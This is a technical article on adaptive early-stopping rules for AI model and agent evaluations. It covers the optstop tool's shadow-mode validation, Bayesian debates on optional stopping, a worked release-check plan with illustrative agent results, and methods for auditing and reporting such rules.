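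The stabilisation rule ends sampling when the interval has almost stopped narrowing. By default, optstop fits a straight line to the last 15 widths and checks whether its slope is close to zero and not becoming steeper. More runs would still narrow the interval, but ever more slowly, although AISI describes this as the point where there is nothing more to learn from the data. The rule therefore limits the number of runs but doesn't guarantee any particular precision. When Pilditch tested it with much looser settings than the defaults, it saved 75% to 81% of runs whether the target width was 0.05 or 0.005. With the default settings, it would not have ended any of the nine validation runs.

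Like the betting methods, both rules require the tasks to come in random order. Inspect doesn't shuffle tasks by default, so the evaluator has to turn shuffling on.

### Nine settings in shadow mode

Pilditch tested optstop in *shadow mode*, in which the evaluator makes every planned run while the software records where it would have stopped. The stopped score and the full score can then be compared using the same set of results, which avoids the additional run-to-run noise of comparing two separate evaluations.

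Each setting had 200 tasks, except one with 198, and ten runs per task. The pass/fail settings used GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard mathematics problems, and GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and on general academic questions. The other six used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on WritingBench, a test of writing quality, with limits of 50, 500 and 5,000 tokens to produce low, medium and high scores. None of the settings involved agents working over many steps. The target width was 0.05.

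| Scoring | Performance | Runs before stopping | Saved | Same score on matched tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Low (5%) | 318 | 84% | Undecided |
| Pass/fail | Middle (50%) | 815 | 59% | Undecided |
| Pass/fail | High (83%) | About 460 | 77% | Yes |
| Rubric, most common score | Low | About 490 | 75% | Yes |
| Rubric, most common score | Middle | 857 | 57% | Yes |
| Rubric, most common score | High | 152 | 92% | Undecided |
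| Rubric, average score | Low | 54 | 97% | Yes |
| Rubric, average score | Middle | 142 | 93% | Yes |
| Rubric, average score | High | 100 | 95% | Yes |

The stopped and full scores differed by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. The saving depended heavily on which statistic optstop estimated. With the 500-token limit, it needed 857 runs to estimate the most common rubric score and 142 to estimate the average.

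The last column comes from a stricter test that compares the two scores task by task. For pass/fail and average scores, Pilditch counted the two as equivalent if a 94% interval for their mean difference lay entirely within ±0.02. The interval ran from −0.010 to +0.025 in the low pass/fail setting and from −0.029 to +0.007 in the middle one. Both results are too imprecise to show equivalence at that margin, but both would pass at ±0.05.

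In the undecided rubric setting, the interval ran from −0.114 to −0.001 on a ten-point scale, so the stopped average was probably slightly too high. Pilditch explains that optstop had stopped when the most common score was certain enough, while the test compared averages. An evaluator who plans to report an average should have optstop track the average.

Pilditch then pooled the nine settings and estimated the mean effect of stopping early at 0.0003, with an interval from −0.002 to +0.003. This is good evidence that early stopping doesn't push scores consistently up or down. The average is less informative about how far off one evaluation might be, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

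The matched comparison also leaves out tasks that the stopped run never reached. In the high average-score setting, optstop stopped after one run on each of 100 tasks. The stopped and full scores on those 100 tasks differed by 0.003, but the stopped score differed from the full 200-task score by 0.022. Most of that gap came from the choice of tasks. The validation kept the tasks in a fixed order, and when Pilditch shuffled them, scores from samples of the same size had a standard deviation below 0.008. A gap of 0.022 would be unusual with tasks in random order, which is a practical reason to shuffle them.

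Comparing the stopped score with the full run's score also makes the stopped score look slightly more accurate than it is, because the full run includes the stopped run's results. In the middle pass/fail setting, these made up 41% of the full run's results, so the typical difference between the two scores would be only about three-quarters of the stopped score's typical error for those tasks.

### What the saving measures

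The savings are relative to a plan of 2,000 runs, which is about what an evaluator would need if they assumed the largest possible variance. Under that assumption, the formula gives 1,884 runs for a 97% interval 5 points wide. At a pass rate of 5%, the same formula with the correct variance gives 358 runs, and optstop stopped after 318. At 50%, optstop stopped after 815 runs, fewer than the formula's 1,884, because part of the outcome variance was between tasks, which doesn't add to the estimate's error when the tasks are fixed.

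Fixed samples of the same size were about as accurate as optstop's. Pilditch calculated scores from the number of runs at which optstop had stopped, using 100 random task orders. On average, these scores were within 0.017 of the full result for pass/fail scoring and within 0.003 for average rubric scores. So the saving came from making fewer runs, and optstop's choice of which runs to make did not noticeably improve accuracy.

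However, the evaluator would not have known the right number of runs beforehand, and it ranged from 54 to 857 across the nine settings. A single fixed size large enough for all nine would have been 857 runs each, or about 7,700 in total. The full plan had 17,980 runs and optstop needed about 3,400, so a smaller fixed plan would have achieved roughly 70% of the saving. The rest came from giving each setting its own size.

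*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar saving without Bayesian methods. The study evaluated 206 vision-language models on a large collection of benchmarks, adding questions in batches and widening the confidence intervals to allow for repeated checks. Stopping at ±2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation cost, and stopping when extra questions added little precision saved 44%. As with optstop, much of the saving was possible because the full benchmark was larger than the chosen precision required.

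Early stopping saves fewer runs in smaller evaluations. In Pilditch's three pass/fail settings, the earliest stop came after 318 runs, so stopping early would have saved nothing in an evaluation planned for 300. Many agent evaluations are about that size.

The number of runs also depends on the target width. In a smaller trial, Pilditch used three benchmarks of 100 tasks with five runs per task, or 1,500 planned runs. Optstop stopped after 117 runs with a target width of 0.2 and after 608 with a target of 0.05. A target four times as narrow should take about 16 times as many runs, but this one took only about five times as many, partly because optstop checks the width at intervals, so the looser target sometimes gave more precision than requested. When Pilditch repeated the stricter trial after reinstalling the software, it took 521 runs, a difference he attributes to random variation in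 the models' answers.

### Which tasks the interval describes

Pilditch also tested the pass/fail intervals on simulated data with known pass rates. Intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The simulations used fixed numbers of runs, so early stopping did not cause the shortfall.

Pilditch attributes the low coverage mainly to small samples. The figures fit a more specific explanation, that the interval describes the tasks tested, while the simulation's "true" rate was the average over the whole population those tasks came from. Within-task variance in the simulated data was ten times between-task variance, so with ten runs per task the two contribute equally to the error in estimating the population average. An interval that allows only for run-to-run variation is then too narrow by a factor of √2, and its coverage falls from 94%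 to about 82%. Under this explanation, the average width at middling pass rates should also be 0.071, and Pilditch reports 0.070.

If this is right, the intervals are more reliable for a fixed benchmark than the 80% suggests, provided optstop has tried every task. They can be far less reliable for claims about new tasks. The earlier example had 100 tasks, five runs per task, a between-task variance of 0.16 and a within-task variance of 0.04. In that case, an interval that contains the average for those tasks 97% of the time would contain the average for all tasks of the same kind only about 36% of the time. More runs per task would narrow the interval and lower the 36% further.

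Coverage was zero when every simulated task had a pass rate of exactly 0 or 1. This is partly because the software keeps each task's estimated pass rate between 0.25% and 99.75% for numerical stability, so the group interval can't include 0 or 100%. The average error was only 0.7 percentage points, which rarely matters for an overall score but matters a great deal if the evaluator needs to show that failures are rarer than one in a thousand.

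Pilditch's test of task order looks more reassuring, though it doesn't measure how often the intervals contain the true rate. Across 15 random orders of each pass/fail and average-score setting, all 90 stopped intervals contained the full-run score, but that score is itself an estimate and shares data with the stopped estimate.

### Rare successes and rare failures

A model that can do a task once in a hundred attempts may fail many times in a row, so when the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, the actual interval has to be less than 0.01 wide.

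Pilditch tested the safeguard on 2,000 simulated results with a success rate of 0.65%. Without it, optstop stopped after 120 runs and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times the actual rate. With it, optstop stopped after 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. With larger multipliers, optstop used between 1,590 and 1,920 runs, and the estimate was only slightly more accurate.

However, this test switched the safeguard on at estimated success rates below 10%, not the default 1%. The estimate after 120 runs was 2.7%, so the default safeguard would have stayed off and optstop would have stopped at the same point. The prior makes the safeguard more likely to stay off because it is centred on a 50% pass rate and pulls low estimates upwards. An evaluator looking for rare abilities should raise the safeguard's threshold well above the success rate of interest.

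The safeguard doesn't apply to systems that nearly always succeed. Pilditch argues that rare failures matter less when the question is how well a model does something it clearly can do. That is reasonable for measuring capability but not for testing reliability. Apart from the safeguard, the pass/fail model treats successes and failures symmetrically. If they were swapped in the simulation, testing of a system that fails 0.65% of the time would stop after 120 runs with an estimated failure rate of 2.7%.

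The evaluator can reverse the safeguard by scoring each failure as 1 and each success as 0, then raising the trigger as before. Even then, a width of 0.01 is too coarse to separate a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%. For claims about failure rates this low, the number of clean runs required by the zero-failure bound is a better target.

### Does the stopping rule affect the evidence?

optstop doesn't widen its intervals to allow for repeated checking. Pilditch justifies this with the *stopping rule principle*, which holds that the reason for ending an experiment doesn't change what its results say about the quantity being measured.

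Suppose two evaluators record the same sequence of 18 passes and two failures, ending in a failure. One planned 20 runs and the other planned to stop at the second failure. If the pass rate is p, the probability of that sequence is p¹⁸(1 − p)² under both plans. Bayes' theorem uses only this probability and the prior, so both evaluators get the same posterior. Berger and Wolpert (1988) give the general argument in *The Likelihood Principle*. A stopping rule that depends only on the observed results determines which sequences can occur, but it doesn't change how the probability of the observed sequence varies with p.

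A frequentist test does give different results for the two plans. If the true pass rate were 75%, the probability of a result at least this good would be 9.1% under the first plan and 3.1% under the second. At the 5% level, only the second evaluator could conclude that the pass rate is above 75%, although both have the same data.

Berger and Wolpert find this hard to defend. In one of their examples, a scientist has 100 measurements with an average two standard errors from zero, which is normally significant. The scientist then mentions that they would have taken 100 more if the result had been unclear. That plan raises the threshold to 2.18 standard errors, so the result is no longer significant, even though the extra measurements were never taken.

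Error Statistics (2025), the blog of the philosopher Deborah Mayo, replies that this example misrepresents frequentist practice. A test planned for 100 measurements keeps its error rate even if the researcher might have been tempted to continue. The error rate depends on the plan actually used. For example, a plan to continue until the average is two standard errors from zero makes a false alarm certain.

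This can happen with Bayesian intervals too. Mayo cites the statistician Peter Armitage, who observed in 1962 that, with a uniform prior, such an experimenter's 95% credible interval is certain to exclude the true value of zero. Berger and Wolpert accept the calculation but reply that values near the observed average are still more plausible than zero, unless there was a special reason to expect zero, in which case the prior should have given it extra weight.

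The width rule is much less open to manipulation than continuing until a particular answer appears. *Optional stopping in data collection* (Doing Bayesian Data Analysis, 2013) compared stopping methods in simulations with a true success rate of 65%. Only stopping at a set precision didn't overestimate that rate. But near 65% the variance changes little with the estimate, so the sample size is almost fixed. Near 0 or 100%, a lucky streak changes both the estimate and the width, and the choice of prior matters more.

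Bayesian intervals have a long-run guarantee under any stopping rule, but only on average over the prior. If the true pass rates of many systems followed the prior, 97% of the 97% intervals would contain the true rate. For a system with one particular pass rate, coverage can be higher or lower. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) describes the corresponding long-run guarantee for hypothesis tests.

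De Heide and Grünwald (2017) show in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* that this is a real limitation when the prior is only a convenient default. They simulated thousands of experiments, some with a real effect and some without, and checked whether the stated odds of an effect matched how often there was one. The odds were accurate, even with early stopping, when they drew the effect size from the prior. When they instead fixed the effect size at one plausible value, the odds were slightly wrong with a fixed sample size and much further off with early stopping. Experiments that stopped early tended to overstate the evidence.

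optstop's group-level prior is a default of this kind. Its prior for single tasks changes with the data, and Pilditch acknowledges that the stopping rule principle doesn't strictly cover it, though its influence fades as runs accumulate. Under the default group prior, only about one system in 900 would pass a typical task more than 99% of the time. The guarantee therefore gives almost no weight to near-perfect systems, although these are the ones for which an evaluator most expects to save runs.

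Evaluators can centre the prior on an earlier version's score. If the new version performs similarly, this prior is more realistic and often leads to an earlier stop. But if the new version is worse, the prior pulls its first estimates towards the old score. Pilditch estimates that the data outweigh a wrong prior after about 10 to 20 tasks, so a regression test that bases its prior on an earlier score should run at least that many tasks before it can stop.

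## Writing the rule down and checking that it works

A stopping rule works only if the evaluator chooses it before seeing any scores. Jarmak therefore advises teams to record, before the first comparison, the smallest change that would affect their decision and the rule for approving a release. Otherwise, a team could move the threshold afterwards to justify whichever decision it prefers.

### A plan for a release check

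Suppose a team will release a new version of an agent only if its average pass rate on 40 chosen tasks is at least 80%. The conclusion concerns these tasks alone, so the error depends on the within-task variance. The team writes down:

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the average pass rate on these 40 tasks at least 80%? |
| Half-width | 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence |
| Pilot and minimum | Four sweeps (160 runs) |
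| Batch size | Two sweeps (80 runs) |
| Maximum | Ten sweeps (400 runs) |
| Task order | A new random order for each sweep |
| Stopping rule | After 160, 240 or 320 runs, stop if the half-width is 5 points or less |
| Verdict | Release if the whole interval is at or above 80%, reject if it is all below, otherwise "undecided" |
| No answer at the maximum | Report the interval and "undecided", keep the old version, add no runs |

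To account for four possible checks, the team accepts a 0.5% chance of error at each of the first three and 3.5% at the last, or 5% in total. The usual multiplier of 1.96 becomes 2.81 for the first three checks and 2.11 for the last. Because most of the 5% goes to the last check, the final interval is only about 8% wider than an ordinary one.

At each check, the team estimates every task's variance from all its runs so far and averages the 40 estimates to get s². The half-width is the multiplier times √(s²/n), where n is the total number of runs. Testing therefore stops after 160 runs if s² is at most 0.051, after 240 if it is at most 0.076, and after 320 if it is at most 0.102. After 400 runs, the half-width would be about 5.3 points even with the worst-case variance of 1/4.

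The team sets a floor of 0.025 on s², which is the value after four sweeps if four tasks each had one result that differed from the other three. Without this floor, 160 straight passes would produce an interval of zero width instead of one from 96.5% to 100%. The exact binomial method gives a similar lower limit of 96.3%.

Every task gets the same number of runs, because four runs are too few to estimate each task's variance well enough for Neyman allocation. The team also decides which runs count. For example, it repeats a run if the test server crashes but scores a run as a failure if the agent runs out of time. It waits for every run in a batch to finish before calculating results, so that they include slow failures.

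Random order matters most for rules that can stop partway through a benchmark. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule of this type for choosing between versions of a program. In replays on public benchmark results, the rule reached a wrong verdict in 2 of 384 replays (0.5%) when tasks were in random order, and in 20.8% when the order was fixed. The release plan checks only after complete sweeps, which removes most of this risk, but shuffling still keeps a temporary server problem from always affecting the same tasks.

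Wang and colleagues also keep the current version when the budget runs out before a decision. A team that wants the option of adding runs should write that option into the plan. For example, *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning*, a 2026 study of models that complete computer-aided design programs, allowed one increase in sample size, which depended on how many paired results differed and not on which side did better. The threshold was 60 differing pairs, and the main comparison had 116 to 126 in each of its three repetitions. The plan ruled out any later increase, even after an unwelcome result.

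### A steady agent and an erratic one

The following results are invented. They show what the plan does with two agents whose pass rates are fairly similar:

| Agent | Runs so far | Pass rate | s² | Half-width | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 160 | 85.0% | 0.042 | 4.5 points | Stop |
| Erratic | 160 | 79.4% | 0.160 | 8.9 points | Continue |
| Erratic | 240 | 77.9% | 0.169 | 7.5 points | Continue |
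| Erratic | 320 | 78.4% | 0.165 | 6.4 points | Continue |
| Erratic | 400 | 78.0% | 0.166 | 4.3 points | Stop at the maximum |

The steady agent passed 30 tasks in all four sweeps and failed four tasks every time. Of the other six, it passed four tasks three times and two tasks twice. Its final interval is 80.5% to 89.5%, so the team releases it after 160 runs.

The erratic agent passed only five tasks in all ten sweeps and had mixed results on the other 35. Its final interval is 73.7% to 82.3%. The team met its precision target but still can't tell whether the agent reaches 80%, so it reports "undecided". Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 1,590 runs, even with a single check at the end.

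The verdict on the steady agent is uncertain because the variance estimate is based on only six tasks. If the true variance were twice the estimate, the half-width would be 6.4 points and the interval would include 80%. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmark scores, uses a more conservative interval when the sample has fewer than 200 items or when fewer than 30 of them show any difference. A team that followed a similar rule would keep testing the steady agent.

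### Auditing the rule on old runs

An evaluator with many completed runs can measure how often a rule gives a wrong interval:

1. Collect a pool with many more runs of each task than the rule normally uses.
2. Draw runs from the pool at random and apply the whole rule to them, including every check.
3. Record the number of runs used and whether the final interval contains the pool's average.
4. Repeat thousands of times and count the misses.

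If the rule works, its 95% intervals should miss the true value about 5% of the time or less. The standard error of the miss rate is about 1.1 percentage points with 400 repetitions and about 0.2 with 10,000.

Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, used a large pool in this way to study fixed numbers of runs. They ran a simulated robot controlled by the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 50 times on each of 54 task variants, or 2,700 runs in total. For every sample size from 1 to 50, they drew that many runs of each variant and recalculated the benchmark score, repeating this 10,000 times.

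The full pool scored 34.59 out of 100. Random samples with six runs per variant had the same average, but the middle 95% of them ranged from 30.65 to 38.51. The first six recorded runs of each variant gave 36.55, almost two points above the full pool's score. About a third of random samples would be at least that far off, so the gap is no sign that the early runs were unusual.

Yuan and colleagues drew runs without replacement, meaning that no run could appear twice in a sample. A sample of 50 therefore contains the whole pool, and all 10,000 samples give the same score. Smaller samples also share runs with the pool, which makes them look too accurate. If M is the number of runs per task in the pool and n is the number drawn,

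variance of the gap between sample and pool = (variance of the sample score) × (1 − n/M).

Applying this formula to the reported range for six runs gives the following approximate half-widths, in points:

| Runs per variant | Compared with the pool | Expected for fresh runs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| 12 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0 | 1.5 |

The score from all 50 runs is therefore uncertain by about 1.5 points, although the resampled spread is zero. The table also casts doubt on one of the paper's main comparisons, in which the Qwen system scored 31.39 without depth data, against a published 28.97 for GPT-6 Astra with different control software. Yuan and colleagues note that the resampling study doesn't directly validate that evaluation, which had six runs per task. If the evaluation was similarly noisy, a lead of 2.42 points could easily be due to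 chance.

An evaluator can avoid the shrinking spread by putting each run back after drawing it. The pool then acts as a simulated agent whose true pass rate is known, and a sample can be any size. But a failure that never occurred in the pool can't occur in the audit. Random draws also hide any drift over time, so the evaluator should replay the runs in their recorded order as well.

One pool is not enough to check a rule, because the rule can work at one pass rate and fail at another. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) simulated its own 95% intervals and found that they worked well at the rates behind its main results. But at a true rate of 3%, they contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. The release plan has a milder form of this weakness. For an agent that fails each task 6.1% of the time, the first check would stop testing with a wrong interval about 3% of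 the time, six times the planned 0.5%.

The evaluator also has to decide which intervals the audit should count. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tested a rule for checking dataset labels that recalculated its interval after every 25 labels. It replayed the rule 100 times with each of two methods of choosing labels. The final interval was right in 96 replays with each method, but all the intervals along the way were right in only 71 replays with one method and 53 with the other. Such a rule may be good enough for a team that sees only the final result, but it is unsafe if managers watch the intervals and can end the test themselves.

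An audit can also show that an interval describes the wrong quantity. When Pilditch replayed the three optstop settings that tracked the most common rubric score, the interval contained the full run's average score in only 13 of 45 replays.

Old runs can't fully predict how a live test will behave. When Wang and colleagues repeated one of their recorded tests with new answers generated at temperature 0, about 6% of the individual scores changed. Both versions of their rule still chose a program that met the requirement, which is encouraging but is only one test.

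### Signs that a rule is failing

If many tasks stop at the minimum number of runs, their results may be steady or may have matched by chance. Suppose a rule stops a task after five identical results. If all 40 tasks have a pass rate of 80%, about 13 of them will stop after five runs. To check for this, the evaluator can pick ten tasks that stopped after five passes and run each five more times. Tasks with an 80% pass rate would produce about ten failures in those 50 runs, while steady tasks would produce almost none. If failures appear, the evaluator should raise the minimum and estimate the variance from all the tasks together.

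When later batches vary more than the pilot, the evaluator should use all the runs so far to recalculate the total number needed, and check whether the model or servers have changed. In the release plan, the evaluator should investigate a two-sweep batch if its variance is more than about 1.5 times the pilot's. If the system has changed, the evaluator should restart the test.

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports a failure of this kind. Its adaptive rule used the spread of one method's results as an upper limit on the spread of the differences between methods. That method was the steadiest, and the actual spreads of the differences were 7.6 to 35 times the limit. The rule therefore reported full power for a study that was too small. If the spreads are standard deviations, the study needed at least 58 times as many runs as the rule assumed. A pilot should measure the quantity the final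 analysis will use.

When a rule stops testing early, there are no later runs to check its decision against. One solution is to choose a tenth of releases at random, before testing, and run them to the maximum in optstop's shadow mode. If every release were as steady as the first invented agent, this would raise the average from 160 runs per release to 184.

The evaluator can then compare the estimate at each stopping point with the runs made after it. For the steady agent, chance alone could produce a gap of about 4 points in one release, but only about 1.3 points in the average over ten releases. A consistent drop after stopping suggests that the rule stops when scores happen to be high. In that case, the evaluator should require fresh runs after the pilot and combine them with the pilot runs using weights fixed in advance.

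The rule can also save nothing compared with a sensible fixed number of runs. Suppose earlier versions of the agent had a within-task variance of about 0.1, and the team plans for 0.125 to be safe. A fixed plan that computes one interval at the end then takes five sweeps, or 200 runs. The adaptive plan uses 40 fewer runs on the steady agent and 200 more on the erratic one. If every release resembled one of these two agents, the adaptive plan would save runs overall only if more than five-sixths were steady. The fixed plan would leave the erratic agent with an interval of ±5.6 points, slightly wider than the target.

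The evaluator should measure savings in money and time as well as runs. In a live test by Wang and colleagues, one version of their rule needed 9,595 results to decide, but the computer had already completed 11,136 runs because it ran them in batches. In a timed test with batches that started small, that version took about as long as running everything.

### What to disclose

Clinical researchers already have a reporting standard for trials that change as results arrive. Dimairo, Pallmann and colleagues (2020), in *The adaptive designs CONSORT extension (ACE) statement*, ask researchers to separate planned changes from unplanned ones. They also ask for the decisions made during the trial, the interim results and evidence on whether the stages were similar. An equivalent report on an AI system would include:

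- the written rule, its date, and any later changes with the reasons for them
- the planned checks, the checks actually made, and the result of each batch
- the number of runs of each task, any excluded runs, and the reason testing ended
- the method used for the interval, and whether it covers only these tasks or new ones too
- the versions of the model, prompts, tools and scoring code, or the test dates if the provider doesn't offer a fixed model version
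- the miss rate from the audit, and the pool of runs behind it.

For the erratic agent, a summary could read:

> The agent passed 78.0% of 400 runs, ten on each of 40 fixed tasks. The 95% interval is 73.7% to 82.3%, adjusted for four planned checks. Testing ended at the planned maximum. The interval includes the 80% release standard, so the result is undecided.

An evaluation report should include individual run scores with the summary where possible, so that readers can recalculate the variance, look for drift and test a different stopping rule.

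### When a fixed number is better

A fixed number of runs is better when runs are cheap. Stopping the steady agent early saves 240 runs. That is worth about $780 at the median cost of $3.26 per run that Ndzomga reported, but only $19 at the lowest cost of $0.08. Saving $19 probably wouldn't pay for the time needed to write and audit an adaptive rule.

Evaluations with few tasks are also poor candidates. Four runs of each of three tasks give a variance estimate with only nine degrees of freedom, the same as a ten-run pilot of a single task.

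Laboratories that want comparable results should agree on a number of runs. Under an adaptive rule, two laboratories could test the same agent, stop after different numbers of runs and publish intervals of different widths. Some measures also depend on the number of runs. An agent with a 90% pass rate on a task has a 66% chance of passing four runs in a row but only a 35% chance of passing ten, so tables of tasks "passed every time" are comparable only if every laboratory uses the same number of runs.

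*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to balance statistical power against their budget when choosing the number of test items and trials. It leaves the acceptability of cheaper versions of evaluations as an open research question. The guidance mainly covers question-and-answer tests, but it says many of its practices also apply to agents.
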